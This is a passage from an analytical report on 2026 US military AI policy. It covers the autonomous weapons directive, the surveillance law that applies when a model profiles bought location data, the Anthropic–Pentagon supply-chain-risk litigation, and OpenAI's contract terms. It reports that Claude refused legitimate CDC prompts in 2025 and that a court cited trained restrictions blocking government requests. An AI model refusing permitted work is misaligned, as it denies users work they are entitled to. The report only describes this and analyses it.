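- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon ("human on the loop") also selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can step in and stop it.

Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. This complicates the contract disputes because a company and the department can both promise "human involvement" and mean different things.

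The central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require a person to approve each strike. A government white paper from August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service explained that a human must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously".

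Suppose a commander studies a stretch of sea and concludes that the only warships there are the enemy's. The commander then launches drones to attack any warship they find inside a marked area over the next two hours, and nobody reviews the individual targets. These drones are autonomous weapons, because "warships" is a general class and not a "specific target group". They would be semi-autonomous if the commander had picked out a particular flotilla, which is a specific target group. The directive allows the autonomous drones if they pass testing and senior review and the commander follows the law of war.

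The defense official who spoke to NOTUS said instead that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous functions. That misdescribes the text, which defines weapons that act without further human input and sets up a process for approving them. The process would be pointless if the directive required a human in the loop. The official may have been describing practice, which is harder to check. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the department is not publicly known to have put Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

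Testing is the directive's second main safeguard. The department must test a weapon's hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Changes made after the initial operational tests require more testing to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features.

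Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. They check, among other things, the test results, the legal review, the training, and whether operators can understand the controls and switch functions off. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. That could slow Hegseth's plan to have new models in use within 30 days of their release, at least for models inside autonomous weapons.

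Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised systems that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they aim at objects such as missiles and not at people
- similar supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming equipment

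The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need". A waiver does not remove the separate requirement that a weapon allow for human judgment. Since the 2026 defense act, the department has had to tell the congressional defense committees about each waiver within 30 days. Basumallik and colleagues report that the notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though the department can add a classified annex. Congress does not have to approve the waiver, and the weapon may already be in use by the time the committees are notified.

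For companies that sell language models, the biggest gap is probably the directive's scope. It covers only weapon systems, and it excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. A model that reads intelligence reports on a classified network and ranks possible targets is arguably not a weapon system. If the military built it into one, the result could still count as semi-autonomous, because the directive's definition allows software to identify targets, prioritize them and cue them to an operator who makes the final selection. Either way, the directive would not require senior review or a minimum time for the operator to spend on each recommendation.

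Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to NOTUS, an average of one every 86 seconds. At that pace, a human decision at the end of the process may be a weak check, although many people were presumably working in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone looked at a given target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes treating a software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring targeting software under the directive's testing and review rules, depending on how the department wrote the new definition.

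### The revision due on 3 September 2026

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth until 3 September to update the directive. No revised text appears to be public, and there is no good public evidence on whether Hegseth signed one. The department may be late, or it may have restricted the new version, although the 2023 version was cleared for public release. A 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. If Hegseth signed a revision on the deadline, he had until 3 October to notify the committees, but the notice need not be public.

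The revision's intended changes are also fairly vague. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the update should ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command and operational authorities. The department must then review the directive every year, which CSIS called its first fixed revision cycle.

Democrats in Congress worried about what a rushed rewrite might remove. On 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS published its article about a week later. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the department, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that the text was written to adapt to new technology and that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons.

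Horowitz's argument is reasonable for weapons that might malfunction and hit American troops. It is weaker for errors that harm foreign civilians, where the military has a less direct interest in reliability. The previous rewrite, in 2023, lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, Breaking Defense reported. In a new version, the most important changes would be to the phrase about human judgment, the two rounds of senior approval, the list of exemptions and the exclusion of systems that are not weapons.

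### Bills that would turn the policy into law

Congress could make some of these choices by statute instead of leaving them to the department. The proposed *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would set review and verification requirements for autonomous weapons. It would also make it policy to maximize the use of autonomy and AI.

The Senate's draft of the 2027 defense act has a better chance of passing, because Congress passes a defense act every year. According to NOTUS, the draft would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law. A Senate committee has approved the rules, according to Arms Control Today's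 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill was not yet final in late October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong limits.

The draft repeats the directive's phrase about human judgment without defining it. The department would keep much of its discretion over what is "appropriate", but it could no longer delete the requirement on its own. Planning an attack with no human judgment at all would be clearly unlawful, so an "any lawful use" clause would exclude such planning even if the vendor had never asked for a limit.

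### The surveillance authorities

The law on surveillance is more crowded. Five rules and concepts come up repeatedly in the contract disputes.

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant, issued by a judge on probable cause. For decades, courts held that people lose this protection for most information they hand to a company, such as the numbers they dial. The Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company, because such records reveal so much about a person's life. The Court called its ruling narrow and expressly left out collection techniques "involving foreign affairs or national security".

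The 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. To target a person there, the government normally needs an order from a special surveillance court. Section 702 of the act lets the government target foreigners abroad through American communications companies. The court approves the program's general procedures but not individual targets. Congress added Section 702 in 2008 as a temporary power and has extended it several times.

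Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, is the basic charter for intelligence agencies and covers much of the collection that FISA does not. It lets agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general approves. The Defense Department's procedures are in DoD Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016. The executive branch can change both the order and the manual without Congress.

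Incidental collection usually means picking up Americans' communications while lawfully targeting someone else. If the National Security Agency monitors a foreign official and an American phones that official, the agency also gets the American's side of the call. Agencies expect this, and they can often keep and search what they collect. Warren applied the term to commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. This stretches its usual meaning, because the agency chooses to buy the whole dataset. But the department's manual defines the term broadly enough to cover any information about Americans that an agency did not deliberately seek, even if it knew the information would be there. As a result, a contract's ban on "deliberate" surveillance of Americans might not cover millions of records that came along with a purchase.

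The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. It generally bars soldiers from making arrests or searching homes. It is not a privacy law, and it does not bar a military intelligence agency from analyzing data for its own foreign intelligence mission.

### An example: profiles from bought location data

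Suppose a defense intelligence agency wants to find people in the United States who may be working for a foreign government. It buys a year of location records from a data broker, which gathered them from ordinary phone apps. Each record has an advertising ID, a time and a place, but no name. The agency loads the records onto a classified network and has a language model work out who owns each phone and write a profile of the owner.

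It is largely settled that no statute specifically bans the government from buying records from ordinary data brokers. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids phone companies to volunteer customer records to the government, but it does not apply to those brokers. FISA's definition of electronic surveillance mostly covers intercepting communications and using surveillance devices, so the government treats buying records as outside that definition. Under the department's manual, information that the public can buy counts as "publicly available", and an agency may collect it if it reasonably believes that an authorized mission requires it.

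Whether the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to buy phone location data is contested. In January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought such data and did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant. The best argument for that view is that the police in *Carpenter* had forced a company to hand over records, while a broker sells willingly and other customers can buy the same data. The argument against it is that the ruling depended on how much location history reveals, and a year of app data may reveal more than a week of phone company records. App users also rarely know that a broker will sell their location data, and some brokers sell only to selected customers, so calling the data "publicly available" overstates how easily anyone can buy it.

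The agency then has to store the data. Because the dataset is large, sensitive and contains information about many Americans, the manual calls for a senior official to consider whether collecting it is reasonable and whether it needs extra safeguards. The agency can generally keep information about Americans for up to five years while it decides whether to retain it permanently. These rules are policy, and the Defense Intelligence Agency went further than they require. It told Congress that it kept US location points in a separate database and had allowed searches of it only five times in two and a half years. The agency had set these extra limits itself and could drop them.

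Next, the model attaches names to the phones. Property and employment records are usually enough to identify the owner of a phone that is at one house every night and one office every weekday. No federal statute specifically forbids an agency from doing this with data it has lawfully bought. The constitutional dispute is whether the analysis is itself a search. The government can rely on the general rule that officials need no new warrant to look at information they already lawfully hold.

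Some courts have treated later analysis of collected data as a separate problem. In 2021, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled against a Baltimore program that photographed the city from the air, because police could use the images to reconstruct people's movements. In 2019, the Second Circuit held that searching a Section 702 database for an American's communications can raise its own Fourth Amendment question. Neither case involved bought data, so the rulings help someone challenging the analysis of such data but don't settle the question.

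The model then writes the profiles, and from a year of movements it can infer that a person attends a mosque, visits a cancer clinic, or was at a protest in June. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, including religion and protest. The act makes exceptions for records that a statute authorizes and for authorized law enforcement activity, and courts have applied the law enforcement exception to some national security investigations. The manual also forbids the department's intelligence agencies to collect information on Americans solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects. A file on everyone at a protest, with no other purpose, would therefore be unlawful. It is much less clear whether the agencies could keep a file on everyone who visited a particular embassy if it incidentally recorded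 their protests and prayers.

Finally, the agency may want to act on a profile. It is settled law that the agency needs a court order to read the person's messages or listen to their calls if they are inside the United States, except in narrow emergencies. The attorney general's procedures govern passing the profile to the FBI, and federal law lets the military share information with civilian police if it collected that information in the normal course of operations. Whether compiling profiles of Americans for the police counts as normal military operations is contested. Soldiers would need separate legal authority to use the profile to arrest the person.

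None of these rules depends on whether an analyst or a model does the work. In the past, an agency could profile only a limited number of people, because an analyst might need hours to identify a phone's owner and study the phone's movements. A model could do this for every phone in the dataset. The manual lists the volume of data as something officials should consider, but no statute makes the program illegal above a certain number of profiles.

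### Whether mass domestic surveillance is already illegal

During the February dispute with Anthropic, defense officials said that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that the department had no interest in it. If they are right, a separate ban in the contract is unnecessary, because "any lawful use" already excludes the practice. The official who spoke to NOTUS similarly said that the military operates "in full compliance with all U.S. laws".

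The officials are right about the kind of surveillance most people picture, since recording ordinary Americans' phone calls in bulk without court orders would violate both the Fourth Amendment and FISA. But federal law has no general definition of "mass domestic surveillance", so officials who don't consider buying data to be surveillance can sincerely deny doing it while buying and analyzing data on millions of people. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 2021 statement shows that at least one part of the department held a similar view.

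In a letter to Hegseth, Warren wrote that the department "regularly acquires vast commercial datasets" containing Americans' personal data. She asked whether the department uses AI to analyze this data or to select Americans for surveillance, and whether the new contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". An answer to the last question would show whether the department and its suppliers count bought data as surveillance.

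The House tried to close this gap in April 2024, when it passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The bill would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not pass it. A court could still rule that the Constitution already forbids such purchases, as the bill's supporters would argue. Until one does, the government can run the location-data program under its own reading of the law, and a vendor whose contract says only "any lawful use" would have to persuade the government's lawyers that they are wrong. A vendor whose contract clearly bans profiling Americans in bulk could object even if the program were legal.

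## Anthropic's refusal, the arguments and the penalty

Anthropic's refusal led to two lawsuits, which produced the most detailed public record of how the department pressed its demand. Much of what follows comes from Judge Rita Lin's August opinion, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which separates the facts both sides accepted from those they disputed.

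### What Anthropic's earlier terms excluded

The military mostly used Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies had agreed to a version of Anthropic's usage policy written for defense work. This version was looser than the commercial policy, allowing offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

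Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two bans. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers. Both sides accepted that Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the models, which mostly settles the disagreement about this among Axios's sources. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Claude Gov could still decline a request because of its training, but that is different from enforcing the policy.

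The department had accepted these terms without apparent concern. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its records show no supply-chain concerns about the company before 2 March 2026.

### The demand and the compromise wording

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses", including by contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

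Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. That 1950 law lets the government direct private production for national defense. Amodei said the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

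The department then made what it called its "best and final" offer, which Anthropic could not accept (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*). Michael told CBS News that the department had offered to acknowledge in writing the laws and policies that already restrict domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic replied that the new language made almost no progress on either issue, but said it was not walking away from the talks (O'Brien, 2026, Associated Press). It also said the compromise included legal wording that would let the department ignore the safeguards at will.

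If Michael described the offer accurately, it added nothing to existing laws and policies, and Anthropic had good reason to think it inadequate. But neither side's public description can replace the clause's actual wording, and Lin's opinion quotes none of the drafts.

Amodei gave a more specific account in a memo to staff, which The Information published in March. He wrote that late in the talks the department offered to accept Anthropic's existing terms if the company deleted a phrase about analyzing data acquired in bulk. This is one side's account, and Amodei later apologized for the memo's angry tone. If his account is right, the dispute had narrowed to roughly the problem of bought data, where the law is weakest. An email from Michael also suggests the gap was small. On 4 March, after the department had formally designated Anthropic a risk, he wrote to Amodei about the latest draft,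 "I think we are very close here."

### Who sets the rules for the military

The department's main argument was about democratic authority. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". On this view, voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they have no say over Anthropic's usage policy.

Anthropic did not claim authority over military decisions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that those decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also accepted that the department could choose another contractor and offered to help it switch. When a company declines to sell a product for some purpose, the government can still pursue that purpose by other means.

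Tillipman pointed out that limits of this kind are also ordinary in procurement. The government accepts them when it wants the product enough, and people don't usually conclude that the vendor has seized power from elected officials.

The department could fairly reply that most vendor restrictions, such as caps on the number of users or bans on copying the software, protect the vendor's business. Anthropic's bans concern what the government does to other people, which is much closer to public policy. If every leading developer insisted on the same ban, the government might have no good substitute, so the companies together would be setting the rule. That was not the situation in February 2026, as Hegseth said when he told Anthropic about its competitors. I think the argument from democratic authority gives the department a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does not explain why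 the department should punish Anthropic for refusing.

### Whether a supplier could stop an operation

Michael made the security argument in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed a red line. On this argument, commanders could not sensibly rely on Claude.

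Anthropic answered with evidence about how it supplies the model, which the government did not rebut. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. To change the model's behavior, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael repeated the claim that Anthropic could shut the model off, but he left it out of his next declaration a week later. The government eventually told the court that it was worried Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into a future version, and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

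The department's argument about uncertainty was better. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering to loosen its ban, but that offer is unlikely to reassure an officer under attack. Later, an Anthropic executive speaking to one of the department's software vendors questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

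A written ban can slow an operation even if the vendor cannot shut off its model, because officers and their lawyers have to work out whether the ban applies, and "lethal autonomous warfare" is not a precise term. But clearer definitions would reduce that problem, and the two sides were already exchanging drafts.

### Whether existing law makes the limits unnecessary

Defense officials also said that they did not want to do anything unlawful, so a promise limited to lawful uses should be enough. In an email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

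Amodei replied that where AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. He gave the example of the government buying Americans' data without a warrant. The department's argument fails for both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons because the law does not rule out either.

The department might resist a contractual ban on "mass surveillance" even if it had no such program in mind, because the ban would give the vendor its own say over what the term means. This weakens another argument available to Anthropic's supporters, who can also ask why the department would resist a ban on something it says it will not do. Still, for a vendor worried about legal surveillance programs, that independent say is much of the ban's value.

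### The argument from reliability

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because, Amodei wrote, current frontier models were not reliable enough for them. He defined these as weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and attacking targets. He wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He supported partially autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

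In a January email to Michael, he said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

The department can answer that it has its own rules for testing weapons and knows far more than Anthropic about combat. It could test Claude, find it unfit and keep it out of a weapon without any contractual ban. This is reasonable if the tests are good and nobody waives them. Anthropic's argument will also stop applying at some point, because models are improving quickly. It is a much better argument for a condition that the department could meet with test results than for a permanent ban. The surveillance objection will not stop applying as models improve, because a more capable model would make the profiling worse.

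### The order to agencies and the ban on contractors

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department later that day.

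Just over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth wrote that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounting. It would also have stopped Amazon, a defense contractor, from selling Anthropic computing power.

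Civilian agencies acted at once. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

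The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. The Justice Department later accepted much of this in court. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department said contractors could use Claude for other work, and that the designation did not even stop them from using Claude under a general license to write software for a military system. The government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the wider ban, but he never withdrew it.

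### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth signed two designations on 3 March, each under a different law, and the challenges to them went to different courts. Both laws let the department exclude a risky technology supplier, but Congress defined the risk differently in each.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the Defense Department | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
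| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it beforehand | Required beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
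| Result in court | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld 2-1 (25 September 2026) |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The obvious less intrusive measure was to stop buying Claude. The government told Lin that ordinary procurement powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memo. Lin thought the normal rules already had ways to handle it.

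### The California ruling

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without them.

Anthropic's best evidence came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing also supported Anthropic, since the same two bans had been in force for two years without trouble and the penalties came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

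The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. It weakened this argument in another filing by saying it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the department's contractual rights. Lin took that as a concession that the company could not have avoided the penalties by signing. She also thought the government's other conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Michael kept negotiating after the designation, and in April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

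Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. The department had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth told Congress that milder measures were unavailable but did not discuss any. Anthropic also won on due process because it had no chance to answer the accusations before the penalties took effect. A response could have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models.

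Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and some agencies were not held liable on particular claims. She permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another vendor by lawful means, MeriTalk reported. Her ruling protects a company from this kind of punishment for its public criticism, but does not give it a right to a contract on its own terms.

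### The appeals court ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit because Congress sends such cases there directly. On 8 April, the court declined to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned at the May hearing whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

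Katsas and Rao formed the majority in September. Katsas's opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), rests on three facts about Claude and the dispute:

- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to keep it from doing tasks the company opposes.
- Those restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked.
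- The argument over an overseas operation left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as it needed.

Section 4713 defines the risk to include the chance that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation to disrupt or manipulate what it does. The majority concluded that the department had "ample support" for finding such a risk. On this reasoning, a vendor that shapes a model through training and has its own views about what the model should do can be a security risk, because the model may fail to do what the military wants. The department would not have to show that the vendor is hostile or plans sabotage.

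The wording of the law gives the majority some support. "Any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary", and people can manipulate something without subverting it. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it. It is a little odd to say a company manipulates its own product by designing it openly and telling the customer about the limits. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's discussions pointed to different threats.

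The evidence of past refusals is also limited. Lin's opinion describes one incident, in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's training can block legitimate government work, but it provides little evidence of how often Claude Gov refused military requests. Anthropic said that, apart from the dispute over terms, it had received only praise from its government customers.

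Both courts recognized that a developer can influence how its model behaves. Lin noted that many technology vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update, so she saw nothing in Anthropic's technology that justified singling it out. The majority treated the company's influence over Claude as part of the risk once a dispute had given the department reason to doubt how the model would perform. Every developer trains its own models, so the same reasoning could apply to other companies that clash with the department over how their models are used. A company that runs its own filters on a live system would have more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The trade group CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in the case, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

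The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the differences between the two laws do not explain why. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. Lin had focused instead on the company's public criticism of the department's demand. The majority's reasoning makes it easier for the government to defend a penalty, because almost any vendor that argues publicly over a contract will also have refused a term.

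Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the definition of a supply-chain risk, but that was the majority's position, so the summary is almost certainly missing a "not".

### The request for a rehearing

The rulings leave Anthropic shut out of defense contracts and subcontracts under section 4713, but Lin's order protects it from the section 3252 designation and from Trump's order to civilian agencies. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny.

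It also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) said it received the formal determination on 19 March, 16 days after Hegseth signed it and ten days after the company sued. The majority had found that the notice was prompt and that the later chance to respond was fair. Whether that is right depends largely on whether the situation was urgent enough for Hegseth to act before giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. Such urgency is hard to reconcile with a six-month phase-out and Michael's email about being close to a deal.

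As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse predicts that it will, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panels that had sided with the executive. That is a small sample, and federal appeals courts rarely grant such requests. If the court agrees, it would normally set aside the panel's judgment while it reconsiders, but the designation would remain in force unless the judges separately suspended it.

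## OpenAI's written limits

OpenAI has published eight sentences of its contract for the Defense Department's classified networks. It released six on 28 February 2026, the day after the two sides reached a deal, and two more on 2 March. OpenAI chose the excerpts, and the public has no complete copy to check them against. The government heavily redacted the contract papers it released, and The Intercept's reports on those papers quoted none of the eight sentences. The deal amended OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, which is an "other transaction" (OT), so no standard federal clauses supply the missing terms. Unpublished sections could change what the published sentences mean, for example by defining key terms or settling which clause prevails in a conflict.

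OpenAI published the text to support its three red lines. The company does not want its models to carry out mass surveillance inside the United States, direct autonomous weapons or make "high-stakes automated decisions", such as social credit scores.

### The general permission

The first sentence lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" if the use is consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Anthropic refused to give essentially the same permission. The sentence forbids what is already illegal, and the military sets its own operational requirements.

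The phrase about protocols is harder to interpret. It may mean the department's protocols, which the department can presumably change. If it also includes OpenAI's safety practices, it could give the company's filters some contractual basis, but "well-established" would be an odd description of safeguards for classified work that OpenAI had only just decided it was ready to do.

Repeating the law in a contract has some value. Tillipman explained in Washington Technology that OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could treat the same violation as a breach of its own agreement. She also concluded that the February text gives OpenAI no independent right to prohibit a lawful use.

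### Weapons and high-stakes decisions

The second sentence bars the department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No US statute requires human control, so the ban depends mostly on DoD Directive 3000.09, which calls only for "appropriate" human judgment, as The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* noted.

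The department could therefore argue that the directive never requires "human control" and that the ban rarely or never applies. OpenAI could answer that both sides meant the directive's rule about judgment, because the clause would otherwise have almost no effect, and courts try to avoid such readings. But the ban is narrow even under OpenAI's reading. A commander who launches drones to attack any warship in a marked area can satisfy the directive by exercising judgment before the launch, and the clause would then allow an OpenAI model to pick the ships.

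The word "independently" excludes another large group of uses from the limit. A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve is not directing a weapon independently, even if the officer approves each target in seconds.

The second half of the sentence works the same way for other "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker". If a department rule requires an official to decide whether to revoke a security clearance, the model can't take over that decision while the rule is in force. If no rule requires a person to decide, the sentence does not apply, however serious the decision is. Both halves turn existing rules into contractual promises but add no new limits.

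The third sentence requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the department deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. It cites Directive 3000.09 (25 January 2023), which already requires such testing for weapons. The sentence might go slightly further than the directive, because it refers to "systems", not weapon systems, so it could cover an unarmed drone that the directive excludes. But it begins with "Per", which suggests the parties were restating the directive's rule, not extending it. The sentence does not mention the directive's two rounds of senior review or its requirement for human judgment.

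### The February sentences on surveillance

When the department handles "private information" in intelligence activities, the fourth sentence requires it to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and its own directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". All of these already applied to the department. The phrase about purpose would add a restriction if it required every intelligence use of the model to have a foreign purpose, but it more naturally reads as a description of the directives.

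The phrase "private information" left the most obvious gap in the February text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the wording would have allowed the department to use location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers.

The fifth sentence prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". A program that monitored ten million Americans would arguably be constrained if it had a retention limit and needed a supervisor's approval. The last five words are hard to parse, but they probably mean that the laws in the previous sentence determine which monitoring is allowed. If so, the fifth sentence forbids nothing that the law permits.

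The sixth sentence bars domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law", an exception that covers everything the law allows. Other applicable law includes the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops to enforce the law at home in some circumstances.

In the same post, OpenAI claimed that its contract made it "explicit" that mass domestic surveillance falls outside lawful use, but none of the six sentences states that.

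### How the backlash changed the text

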